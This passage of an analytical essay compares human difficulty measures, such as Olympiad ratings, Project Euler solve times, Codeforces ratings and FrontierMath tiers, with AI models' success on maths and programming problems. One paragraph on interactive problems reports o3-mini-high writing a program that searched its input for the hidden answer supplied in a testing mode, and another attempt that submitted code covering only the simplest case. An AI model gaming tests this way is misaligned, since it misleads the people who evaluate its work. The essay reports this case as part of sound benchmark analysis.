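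The solve rates broadly follow the order that the human ratings predict. But there are only four problems at level 6, and GPT-5 solved each of them at least once in four attempts, so Epoch attributes its 31% failure rate at that level to unreliability. The task also changes from giving a number at level 6 to writing a proof at level 7. Developers had trained models mainly on problems with short answers, so the format may explain some of the difficulty of the higher levels.

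Level 8 covers a wide range, and Chen's finer ratings fit the AI results better than the level does. Models had solved problems rated 20, 25 and 30, but when Epoch gave the public version of Google's Deep Think a 2024 IMO problem rated 35, it failed all ten attempts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the public version is weaker than the experimental one.

There is very little evidence on level 9. Epoch added a third problem, from the 2024 IMO, which the public Deep Think also failed ten times. A model that could solve half of all level 9 problems would still fail three in a row one time in eight. Another kind of AI system, Google's AlphaProof, had already solved the third problem in 2024, when almost no contestants did. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check.

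### The 2025 Olympiad

At the 2025 IMO, experimental models from Google and OpenAI both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The IMO's *Results* page lists 72 human gold medallists that year. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2025) for Australia ranks two contestants with 35 points joint 27th, so 26 contestants scored higher than the models and the other 46 gold medallists had the same score.

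Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this result revealed little about AI progress, because the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Chen rated the five solved problems at 25 or below and the unsolved sixth at 50, a rating Chen had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The contest therefore showed only that the experimental models' limit was somewhere between 25 and 50. Epoch did see an advance in reliability, since the models had only one submission and left no logical gaps in the five proofs.

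The result is also weak evidence that human difficulty predicts AI success. Even if the two were unrelated, a model that failed one of six problems would have a one-in-six chance of failing the hardest. Results from weaker models are better evidence about the order of difficulty, because those models fail more problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six public models on the same exam. Each model attempted each problem four times. In each attempt, it wrote 32 proofs and chose the best by judging a knockout tournament between them. Human experts then graded the chosen proof.

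| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Australian team's average | Six public models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 6.7 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.2 | 0 |

The rank correlation between Chen's difficulty ratings and the models' scores is 0.52, on a scale from 1 (the models always score lower on problems rated harder) to −1 (they always score higher). A random order would agree at least this well about one time in six. Chen rated the two problems differently in 14 pairs, and in 10 of these the models scored lower on the problem rated harder, a concordance of 71%.

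Most of this agreement comes from problem 6. Without it, the rank correlation falls to 0.15, and only five of nine pairs are in the expected order. The models did worse on problem 1, the easiest for people, than on problems 3, 4 and 5. They scored almost no points on problem 2, where the Australian team lost only two of 42 points.

### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, AI systems solved the whole exam. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored 42 out of 42, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers graded its model's solutions and that the rules prohibited human help.

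The sixth problem was probably easier than the previous year's. Seven of the 24 contestants from the United States, Singapore, the United Kingdom and New Zealand got full marks on it. AI's perfect scores therefore don't show how it would have done on another problem rated 50, although AI was solving open research problems by then.

The software company Cline ran eight models, including weak ones, on the 2026 problems. Their scores in Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) range from 16 to 42 points, which is enough variation to compare with human scores. The four teams' scores in the table come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) and the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) listings for the United States, Singapore and New Zealand.

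| Problem | Median of all contestants | Average of the four teams | Average of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

This time the models' scores and the contestants' medians give nearly the same order. Their rank correlation is 0.88, and 12 of the 13 pairs with different medians are in the expected order. If the four teams' averages replace the medians, the correlation is 0.89, which a random order would reach about once in 60 tries.

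| Human measure | Rank correlation with AI scores, 2025 | Rank correlation with AI scores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Contestants' scores | 0.17 (one team) | 0.89 (four teams) |

Together, the two contests suggest a positive link between human difficulty and AI difficulty, but its strength depends heavily on which problems the jury chooses. The results do not establish that human difficulty became a better predictor between the two years, because six problems are very few and the tests differed. Cline kept each model's best score on each problem from several attempts, and other AI models graded the proofs. The 2025 figures are also low mainly because of two problems involving geometry.

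The strongest models contribute almost nothing to the 2026 figures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 on every problem, so its scores can't show which problems were harder. Claude Fable 5 lost only one point, on problem 3. The link between human difficulty and a model's results appears only while the model solves some problems and fails others, and that period can be short. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, whereas the best models had scored close to zero a year earlier.

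### Geometry, combinatorics and the Putnam-like problems

AI models' weak spatial intuition may explain the inversions at the 2025 IMO. Problem 1 asks about lines that cover a triangular grid of points. A person can see that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen makes this step in a sentence, while the experimental models that solved the problem needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch thinks the models lack the spatial intuition that makes the step obvious to people.

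Language models usually handle geometry by converting the figure to coordinates and working through pages of equations, which contestants rarely have time to do. Weak models make a mistake somewhere in the calculation, which would explain the scores near zero on problem 2. The stronger experimental models completed it. Geometry may therefore be harder than its human rating suggests for weak models, but not for models that can calculate reliably. It stopped being a special obstacle for specialised systems earlier. Google's AlphaGeometry 2, which works in a formal language made for geometry, easily solved the only geometry problem at the 2024 IMO.

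Another inversion that year involved combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. AlphaProof solved problem 6, an algebra problem that Chen rates at 40, but failed problem 5, a combinatorics problem he rates at 35. About a third of contestants got full marks on problem 5, and hardly any did on problem 6. AlphaProof solved problem 6 by repeatedly applying the property given in the problem, which amounted to a long case-by-case analysis that no person would want to write. Problem 5 could not be solved that way. Epoch notes that combinatorics problems tend to need less background knowledge and more originality, so being good at working through many cases helps a system less on them.

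Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025) wrote 96 problems for Google DeepMind in the style of the Putnam Competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, and reported the results in *Putnam-like dataset summary*. The problems form eight sets, each with two parts of six problems ordered from level 1 (easiest) to level 6 (hardest). Six models attempted every problem, and the researchers graded the 576 solutions from 0 to 10. As expected, models did best on levels 1 and 2 and worst on levels 5 and 6, but they scored higher on level 4 than on level 3 (one-sided p = 0.02), an apparent inversion of the intended order.

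Bieganowski and colleagues suggest that people may overrate the difficulty of problems that need long calculations or a lot of knowledge, which suit AI models. But the mix of subjects could explain part of level 4's lead over level 3. Eleven of the 16 level 3 problems are in analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes calculus, compared with seven of the 16 at level 4, and models scored below average on analysis. If every problem had its subject's average score, level 4 would be about half a point ahead. The actual gap, inferred from the reported p-value, is roughly 1.2 points, so the mix of subjects would account for about 40% of it.

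The p-value also overstates the evidence, because six models' solutions to the same problem are not independent. Bieganowski and colleagues report that human results at the real Putnam show the same kind of irregularity, and they recommend treating levels 3 and 4 as a single medium group. The setters' rating therefore predicts AI scores well when problems are sorted into three broad groups, but it doesn't reliably order problems within a group. The dataset has no geometry or combinatorics, so it can't show whether the Olympiad inversions also occur at university level.

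### Fastest times on Project Euler

Olympiad exams don't record the time contestants spend on each problem, but Project Euler, a website with problems that require both mathematics and programming, records how soon after publication each user submits the correct numerical answer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) compares these times with 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. The attempts come from 26 configurations, each a model with a particular effort setting and sometimes extra software that lets it retry or break up the problem.

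Human time is measured as the geometric mean of the five fastest solve times, which is more stable than the time of the first solve alone. The fastest users probably started soon after publication, while slower times on the site can include hours or days before a user opened the problem.

The first of their three models concerns effort and comes from a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If people are better at ruling out hopeless approaches, an AI system's effort should grow faster than human time as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt wrote this as

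AI effort = a × (human time)^b

where b above 1 means that AI falls further behind on harder problems. They measured effort as all the tokens a model generated on a problem, including in failed attempts, divided by its number of successes. They left out any problem that a model solved less than half the time, since one lucky success would otherwise decide the result.

The exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations that could be compared. It was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.64 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 0.64, the model uses only 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. This contradicts Gowers's prediction, at least for the problems these models can usually solve. The result also holds when the cut-off changes. GPT-5.4's exponent rises to 0.75 if problems solved a quarter of the time count, and falls to 0.51 if the model must solve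 them three quarters of the time.

Holmes and Schmitt suggest several explanations for exponents below 1. Models write code much faster than people, and programming may take up a larger share of the work on hard problems. Models may also waste tokens checking their work on easy ones. Errors in the human times would also lower the exponent, just as they flatten a success curve. GPT-5.4's true exponent would be 1 if error accounted for a little over a third of the variance in the logarithm of human time. So the exponents don't firmly establish that AI effort grows more slowly than human time.

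How well human time predicts which of two problems is harder depends more on the scatter around the line than on the exponent. Human time often explains 40% to 60% of the variation across problems in how many tokens a model needs to solve them. By the formula for concordance, this means that the problem that takes humans longer also takes the model more tokens in 72% to 78% of pairs. That is close to the three pairs in four for METR's software tasks longer than a minute, though here the measure is tokens needed for success and the hardest problems are missing.

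The second model concerns the chance of success. It assumes that a solver runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each unit of human time:

chance of success = e^(c × human time)

where c is negative. The chance then halves with every further stretch of a fixed length, the half-life, which is 4.1 hours for GPT-5.4. To test this, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time, divided them into six equal groups and compared each group's average success rate with the curve. Across 22 configurations, the median R² was 0.92.

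This R² would be much lower for individual problems, because averaging removes most of the scatter between them. With about eight problems in each group, an R² of 0.92 for group averages corresponds to only about 0.6 for single problems. Even 0.6 is probably too high, because Holmes and Schmitt dropped groups in which a model solved nothing, and the curve might have fitted those groups badly. R² also varies with the number of groups. For GPT-5.4, it is above 0.98 with four to six groups but between 0.85 and 0.89 with seven or eight.

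The third model, METR's success curve, gives 50% time horizons of 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4, 3.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between each AI model's 50% and 80% horizons implies slopes of about 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 per doubling of human time, steeper than METR's average of 0.6 on software. A stronger link between human time and AI success is plausible here because every problem has the same format and all the human times come from the same website.

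METR's curve and the exponential curve give nearly the same predictions for problems up to the horizon, then diverge. For a problem ten times as long as GPT-5.4's horizon, METR's curve gives a 6% chance of success and the exponential curve gives about 0.1%. The data can't show which is right, because for each of these three AI models, only three or four of the 50 problems are longer than its horizon.

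The horizons also depend on which solvers' times are used. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours when Holmes and Schmitt use only the fastest solver, but 107 hours when they use the 50 fastest, partly because many of those people started late. The same change lowers the slope from 0.8 to about 0.5 per doubling. The growth of the horizons also depends on this choice. Holmes and Schmitt estimate a doubling time of about 75 days from seven models released between March 2025 and March 2026, and describe it as a summary of their data rather than a stable law.

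Holmes and Schmitt point out that some of the fastest solvers may have used AI, especially on recent problems. If they did, AI use would have shortened the recorded human times on problems that AI can solve, and human time would seem to predict AI success better than it does.

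## Programming contests: problem ratings and AI solve rates

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, bases a problem's difficulty rating on who solved it, whereas Project Euler's times show how fast the best people were. Contestants write programs, which the site runs on hidden tests. After the contest, Codeforces rates each problem on the same scale as the contestants. A contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own.

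### One scale for people and problems

For a contestant rated r and a problem rated d, the formula is

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

A contestant has a 76% chance of solving a problem rated 200 points below them and a 91% chance on one rated 400 points below. These chances follow the same success curve, with rating points in place of the logarithm of human time. Each extra 100 points of difficulty lowers the log-odds of success by 0.58. At METR's average slope, doubling the length of a software task lowers an AI system's log-odds of success about as much as 104 extra rating points lower a contestant's.

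Unlike METR, Codeforces fixes the slope in advance and finds the rating that best fits the human results. For example, if 10% of contestants rated 1400 solve a problem, their results imply a rating of 1400 + 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 1780. Such a rating is better than a plain count of solvers, which depends on the date and time of the contest (chenmark and yj12, 2016, *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*).

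The ratings are still inaccurate when people skip problems. MikeMirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, explained in 2020 that hard problems in beginners' contests often got inflated ratings because the formula counted strong visitors who didn't try them as having failed. A revised formula reduced the error but didn't remove it. Problems with the same rating can also differ in how sharply they separate strong contestants from weak ones. Codeforces user greateric has proposed a second number to mark "hit or miss" problems, for which a contestant's rating is a weaker predictor of success.

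### OpenAI's table of 102 problems

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a table of results for an early version of o3 on every problem in 12 Codeforces contests held after the model's training data ended. For each problem, the table gives the difficulty rating, how many of o3's 1,162 attempts passed all the tests, and the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen attempts passes. It also shows whether o3 solved the problem when it ranked its own attempts and submitted up to ten of the best.

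In one contest, 848 samples (73%) passed on problem 1943D1, which is rated 2400, but only 116 (10%) passed on problem 1943A, which has a lower rating of 1300. A person with an even chance of solving 1943A would solve 1943D1 about once in 560 tries.

Such large inversions are uncommon. The rank correlation between rating and the number of passing samples is −0.82, which corresponds to a concordance of about 81% by the formula used for other tasks. Counting the pairs directly and leaving out ties gives 84%. The agreement depends heavily on how far apart the two ratings are:

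| Difference in rating | Pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|
| 100 to 300 points | 60% |
| 400 to 900 points | 80% |
| 1,000 points or more | 95% |

A 300-point gap between two problems' ratings changes a person's odds of success by a factor of 5.6, but it was a weak predictor of which problem was harder for o3. Among the 40 problems rated from 2000 to 2900, where o3's results varied most, the higher-rated problem was harder for o3 in only 57% of pairs.

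A few ratings are probably wrong. Problems 1909I and 1919H are rated 1900 and 2000, but each comes last in its contest, right after a problem rated 3500, and o3 never solved either. Leaving them out raises the overall concordance only to 85%, so most of the inversions have another cause.

The table also shows how much the number of attempts matters. The last column below applies the Codeforces formula to a person rated 2724, the rating OpenAI estimated for o3 with ten ranked submissions.

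| Problem rating | Problems | Samples that passed | Solved with ten ranked submissions | Expected for a person rated 2724 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1400 | 28 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 1700 to 2400 | 32 | 51% | 91% | 96% |
| 2500 to 2900 | 18 | 22% | 72% | 52% |
| 3000 to 3500 | 24 | 1% | 13% | 5% |

With ten ranked submissions, o3's results are fairly close to those of a strong human. In pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved problem has the lower rating 92% of the time, about the same as the figure for first-solve times on Cybench.

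Single samples give a much flatter curve than the formula predicts. More than 90% of samples passed on 32 of the problems, and fewer than 10% passed on 42. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, most of the uncertainty about whether o3 would succeed came from differences between problems of equal human difficulty. Choosing from 1,162 samples made up for some of this, because o3 could solve a problem even when almost all its samples failed. For example, it solved problem 1975D, rated 1700, with only nine passing samples.

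### LiveCodeBench and its steep slope

METR found that the chance of success fell much faster with human time on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems mostly from the practice site LeetCode and the contest site AtCoder, than on METR's own tasks. METR estimated that people take 8 minutes on an easy LiveCodeBench problem, 20 on a medium one and 40 on a hard one, so hard problems take 5 times as long as easy ones. METR calculated that they would have to take about 40 times as long for the two slopes to be equal. The LiveCodeBench slope was therefore about 2.3 times as steep, or roughly 1.4 per doubling of human time.

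These times are rules of thumb, based on how long one METR researcher took on LeetCode problems while preparing for job interviews. The slope measures how AI success changes across three difficulty labels that METR converted to minutes. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length, and a label can capture those differences. LiveCodeBench is therefore better evidence for using human difficulty labels than for using human time.

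### Which problems the ratings misjudge

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on harder problems, mainly from Codeforces and the international student contests. The models had no tools and made one attempt at each problem. Every model did worse on problems rated from 2000 to 3000 than on easier ones, and none solved a problem rated above 3000.

| Model | Rated up to 2000 | Rated 2000 to 3000 | Rated above 3000 |
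|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The order no longer holds when the problems are sorted by kind. Contest medallists labelled each problem by the methods it requires, and Zheng and colleagues calculated a separate rating for each model on each kind, which accounts for differences in difficulty that success rates leave out. o4-mini-high solved 75% of "two pointers" problems, which involve scanning a list from two positions, and 37% of problems that need a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about parts of a list quickly. But the segment tree problems had much higher difficulty ratings, so the model's own rating was 2495 on them and 1923 on the two pointers problems.

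| Compared with their human ratings | Kinds of problem |
|---|---|
| Easier for models | Segment trees and other data structures, graphs, combinatorics, dynamic programming (building an answer from smaller cases) |
| Harder for models | Game theory, greedy and constructive problems, problems with many special cases, interactive problems |

o4-mini-high's rating was about 1500 on interactive problems, where the program has to exchange messages with a judging program. By the Codeforces formula, it would solve about 95% of segment tree problems rated 2000 but only 5% of interactive problems with the same rating. The exact figures are uncertain because the collection has only 38 segment tree problems and 21 interactive ones. Human contestants' results varied less across problem types.

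Many of the problems that were easier for models require long pieces of standard code. People have to remember this code and write it without mistakes before time runs out, which raises the problem's difficulty rating, while a model has seen it many times in training. Many of the problems that were harder for models depend on a single observation, after which the program may be only twenty lines long. Zheng and colleagues found a pattern of errors that fits this explanation when they compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in implementing it.

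Bieganowski and colleagues suspected a similar pattern in university mathematics. However, the name of a subject is a poor predictor of how well AI does on its problems. Combinatorics was a weak point for AI at the Mathematical Olympiad but one of o4-mini-high's best subjects on programming problems, probably because these more often involve counting by known methods.

The models' behavior may explain some of their weakness on interactive problems. On one such problem, o3-mini-high wrote a program that looked for the hidden answer in its input, where the site supplies it in a special testing mode. On another try, it thought for less than a minute and submitted a program that handled only the simplest case. More attempts helped most on several of the kinds of problems that depend on an observation, since a model can guess a rule and see whether it passes.

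How hard a given rating is for AI may also change over time. o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over successive contests in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to about 1400. Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters had begun to choose problems that models do badly on, to limit cheating. If so, a new problem rated 2000 would be harder for AI than an older one with the same rating. Cheating itself can make the human measure look like a better predictor than it is, as on Project Euler.

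### The 2025 university finals

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 of the best university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit. The best human team solved 11. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the one OpenAI called the hardest.

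Google's result is more informative about which problems were harder for AI. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the 12 problems. Within half an hour, it solved Problem C, about sending liquid through a network of ducts, which no university team solved. Human teams did solve both problems that Gemini missed. Pairing Problem C with each of those two problems gives two inversions, so at least two of the 20 pairs of a solved and a missed problem are inversions.

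### Contests in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were outscoring the best people at several contests. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600, according to Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026).

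Human difficulty is a poor predictor of how high such scores will be. A smaller Nemotron model scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems. On the same problems, it scored 291 after further training, and 468 when it could also generate, test and revise many solutions.

At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C quickly, D after about three hours, and E last, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No person solved C or E. At least one person apparently solved D, so C seems to have been harder than D for people, though the system solved C much sooner. The programmer Psyho, who followed the contest closely, singled out D and E as unusually hard, which matches the system's results better than the human ones. But Psyho was also watching the system struggle with both problems,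 so that judgment isn't fully independent evidence.

For most Codeforces problems, ratings probably no longer help predict whether the strongest models will succeed. An early version of o3 solved 57 of the 60 problems rated below 2500 when given ten ranked submissions, and later systems are far stronger. The problems that remain hard for these models are at the top of the scale, where human ratings are least informative because so few people solve them. Ten of the 102 problems in OpenAI's table share a rating of 3500, so the rating can't rank them by difficulty.

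The time a system needs may separate such problems better than whether it solves them. OpenAI's system usually solved every problem from earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour, but it took hours on problems D and E. Researchers could compare such times with human ratings, as Holmes and Schmitt compared tokens with human time on Project Euler. This would require enough people to solve the hardest problems for their ratings to be meaningful.

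## Research mathematics: experts' ratings of hard and open problems

Codeforces can rate a problem reliably only if enough contestants solve it. In research mathematics, often only the problem's author has solved it, or no one has. Forecasters then have to rely on an expert's opinion of how hard the problem is, or on indirect signs such as its fame, its age and how much people have worked on it.

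### FrontierMath's tiers

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A program can check each answer, which is often a whole number. The writers and reviewers rated every problem on the background knowledge it requires, the hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and the further hours needed to work out the answer. Epoch sorted the problems into three tiers, roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level, and in 2025 added a fourth tier of exceptionally difficult ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

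Models from 2025 did worse on Tier 4 than on the first three tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% on Tier 4, a drop of about 0.96 in log-odds. At METR's average slope, tripling the length of a software task would lower the log-odds of success by the same amount. The gap is therefore modest for problems that experts had singled out as exceptional.

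Problems within Tier 4 also differed a lot in how hard they were for the model. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs and eight altogether, so it solved four problems in both runs. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, the average overlap would have been less than one problem.

Mistakes in the problems caused some of their apparent difficulty. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). The share was similar in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%), so these errors probably don't explain the gap between the two groups.

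By September 2026, AI models could solve almost all of the fourth tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the corrected version, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The experts had correctly judged which group of problems was harder for AI, but scores on that group rose from 19% to nearly 100% in less than a year.

### Was the third tier really harder?

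In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems when it could run code, including more than 28% of the research-level problems in Tier 3. The research-level problems thus seemed barely harder for the model than the rest. In Epoch's own test, o3-mini solved only 11% of problems, and its solve rate was much higher on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by an employee of the European AI Office, argues that many Tier 3 problems turned out to need few ideas. The essayist could not get o3-mini to solve a Hungarian school competition problem that five eighth- and ninth-graders had solved. He or she blames FrontierMath's answer format, because a model can sometimes reach a number by routine calculation where a proof would require a new idea. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath replied that the problems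 also vary greatly in how easy the answer is to guess.

The two sets of results are hard to compare. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer than ordinary users can. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, about 45 of them in Tier 3. If o3-mini solved 28% of the Tier 3 problems and 32% overall, it solved about 33% of the rest. That 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so Tier 3 could be as easy for the model as the other tiers, or the model's solve rate on it could be 20 points lower.

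### Eight human teams

A contest that Epoch AI organised at MIT provides a check on the ratings. Eight teams, made up of about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, using the internet but not AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. No team solved more than 26%, but together the eight teams solved 35%.

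The background rating predicted both human and AI success. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Epoch reports:

| Background required | Problems | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate level or below | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Above undergraduate level | 15 | 2 | 1 |

o4-mini solved only one of the 15 problems that required more advanced knowledge. One might expect the required background to matter less for a language model, which was trained on far more mathematics than any contestant has read, but such problems are probably harder in other ways too.

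The teams' results predicted o4-mini's successes even better. All five problems that o4-mini solved were among the eight that at least one team solved, which would happen by chance about once in 600 tries. Pairing each problem that o4-mini solved with each one it missed gives 90 pairs. In 75 of them, only the problem that o4-mini solved had a human solution, and in the other 15 both did, so there were no inversions. However, a team may have failed to solve a problem only because it ran out of time, since each team had less than one person-hour per problem.

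The difficulty tiers predicted scores less well. Tier 3 made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch adjusted for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and o4-mini's to 37%, so the lower tiers were easier for both. But o4-mini had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so problems in the same tier can evidently differ enough to double a model's score. Epoch suspects that the contest's Tier 1 and 2 problems were easy for their tiers.

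### Epoch's unsolved problems

In early 2026 Epoch AI started a second collection, of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch's *FrontierMath* page for these open problems has listed 50 since July. Nobody knew a solution to any of them when Epoch chose them, but a program can check a proposed solution to each.

Epoch AI sorts these problems into several tiers of significance, based on the opinions of mathematicians and an editorial board (*About FrontierMath*). Significance is an indirect sign of difficulty, because mathematicians tend to work hardest on important problems and usually solve the easy ones early.

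AI seems to have solved the less important problems first. In August 2026, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that AI had solved three of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. This is weak evidence, because even if all three came from the less significant half, that would happen about one time in eight if significance made no difference.

The count also depends on how Epoch assigns credit. Epoch provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their places. It initially credited humans with solving a problem about the symmetry group M23 that same month, because one of the solution's authors said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September Epoch added a label for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI.

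Epoch has also revised its judgments of significance. In March it removed a problem that an AI system had already solved, because no solution to it would be worth publishing. In July it removed another that, in hindsight, did not seem notable enough. If problems look less important once they are solved, significance ratings will seem to predict AI success better than ratings made beforehand would. Removing solved problems of low significance has the opposite effect, because it deletes cases in which a low rating correctly predicted AI success. Epoch could avoid both distortions by freezing the ratings before any AI system tries the problems.

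### Fame and age

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. AI systems solved these problems alone or gave people heavy assistance. Fame clearly did not put a problem out of reach.

It is harder to say whether fame made AI more or less likely to solve a problem. Mathematicians have usually put more effort into famous problems without solving them, but AI companies also have more reason to spend computing time on them. A fair test would compare famous problems with obscure ones that had received as much AI effort.

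False conjectures don't seem to explain much of the wave of AI results, even though an AI system may find, by a long search, a counterexample to a statement that people can spend decades trying to prove. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Even before AI, a conjecture's age was a poor sign of its difficulty. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the time to a proof roughly follows an exponential distribution with a half-life of 100 years. Under that distribution, a conjecture open for 200 years is as likely to be proved in the next decade as one open for 20. If difficulty varied widely and people worked equally hard in every period, conjectures that had been open longer should be proved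 at a lower rate. Growth in the number of mathematicians may have hidden that slowdown.

At this historical rate, about 0.35 of 100 conjectures would be resolved in six months. djbinder counted 32, roughly ninety times as many, though the two lists differ. Neither the age nor the fame of the problems could have predicted this change in speed.

### Hard, or hardly tried?

A problem can be open because it is hard or because few people have tried it. The fact that it is open gives only a lower limit on the human time needed to solve it, as a baseliner's failed attempt does for a task.

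In a simple model, the effort people have already spent on an open problem is an excellent guide to whether AI can solve it. Suppose problems need from 1 to 100,000 hours of expert work, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and people solve each one as soon as they have put in the required hours. If an AI system can solve every problem that needs up to 1,000 hours, it will solve half of those still open after 10 hours of human effort and none of those still open after 10,000.

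The real results don't fit it well, since AI systems solved many heavily studied problems within months. One reason may be that these systems combine methods that few people know together. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own techniques in AI solutions to two problems he considers as far apart as they could be. Thousands of hours of work by specialists in one field may be a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a system that also knows another relevant field.

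People also choose which problems AI systems try. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the usual approach as picking a problem, perhaps not a famous one, that a respected mathematician liked enough to publicise. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August had come from problems posed by Paul Erdős. Problems chosen this way cover a narrow range of difficulty. Tao (2026) points out that most possible problems are not worth attention, often because they are too easy or too impossible for anyone to learn from them. This narrow range can hide a link between experts' difficulty ratings and AI success.

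Unreported failures are another obstacle. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, at a cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model behind the company's 6 October release produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. OpenAI says 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. An earlier announcement reported a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems are included and how much computing each one gets.

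The 372 problems on which the model had results include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model had results on 18% of them and on 8% of the other 3,500. If it posed fewer of the 500, the success rate on those was higher than 18%. The model therefore succeeded more often on the important problems, the opposite of what one would expect if they were harder for AI.

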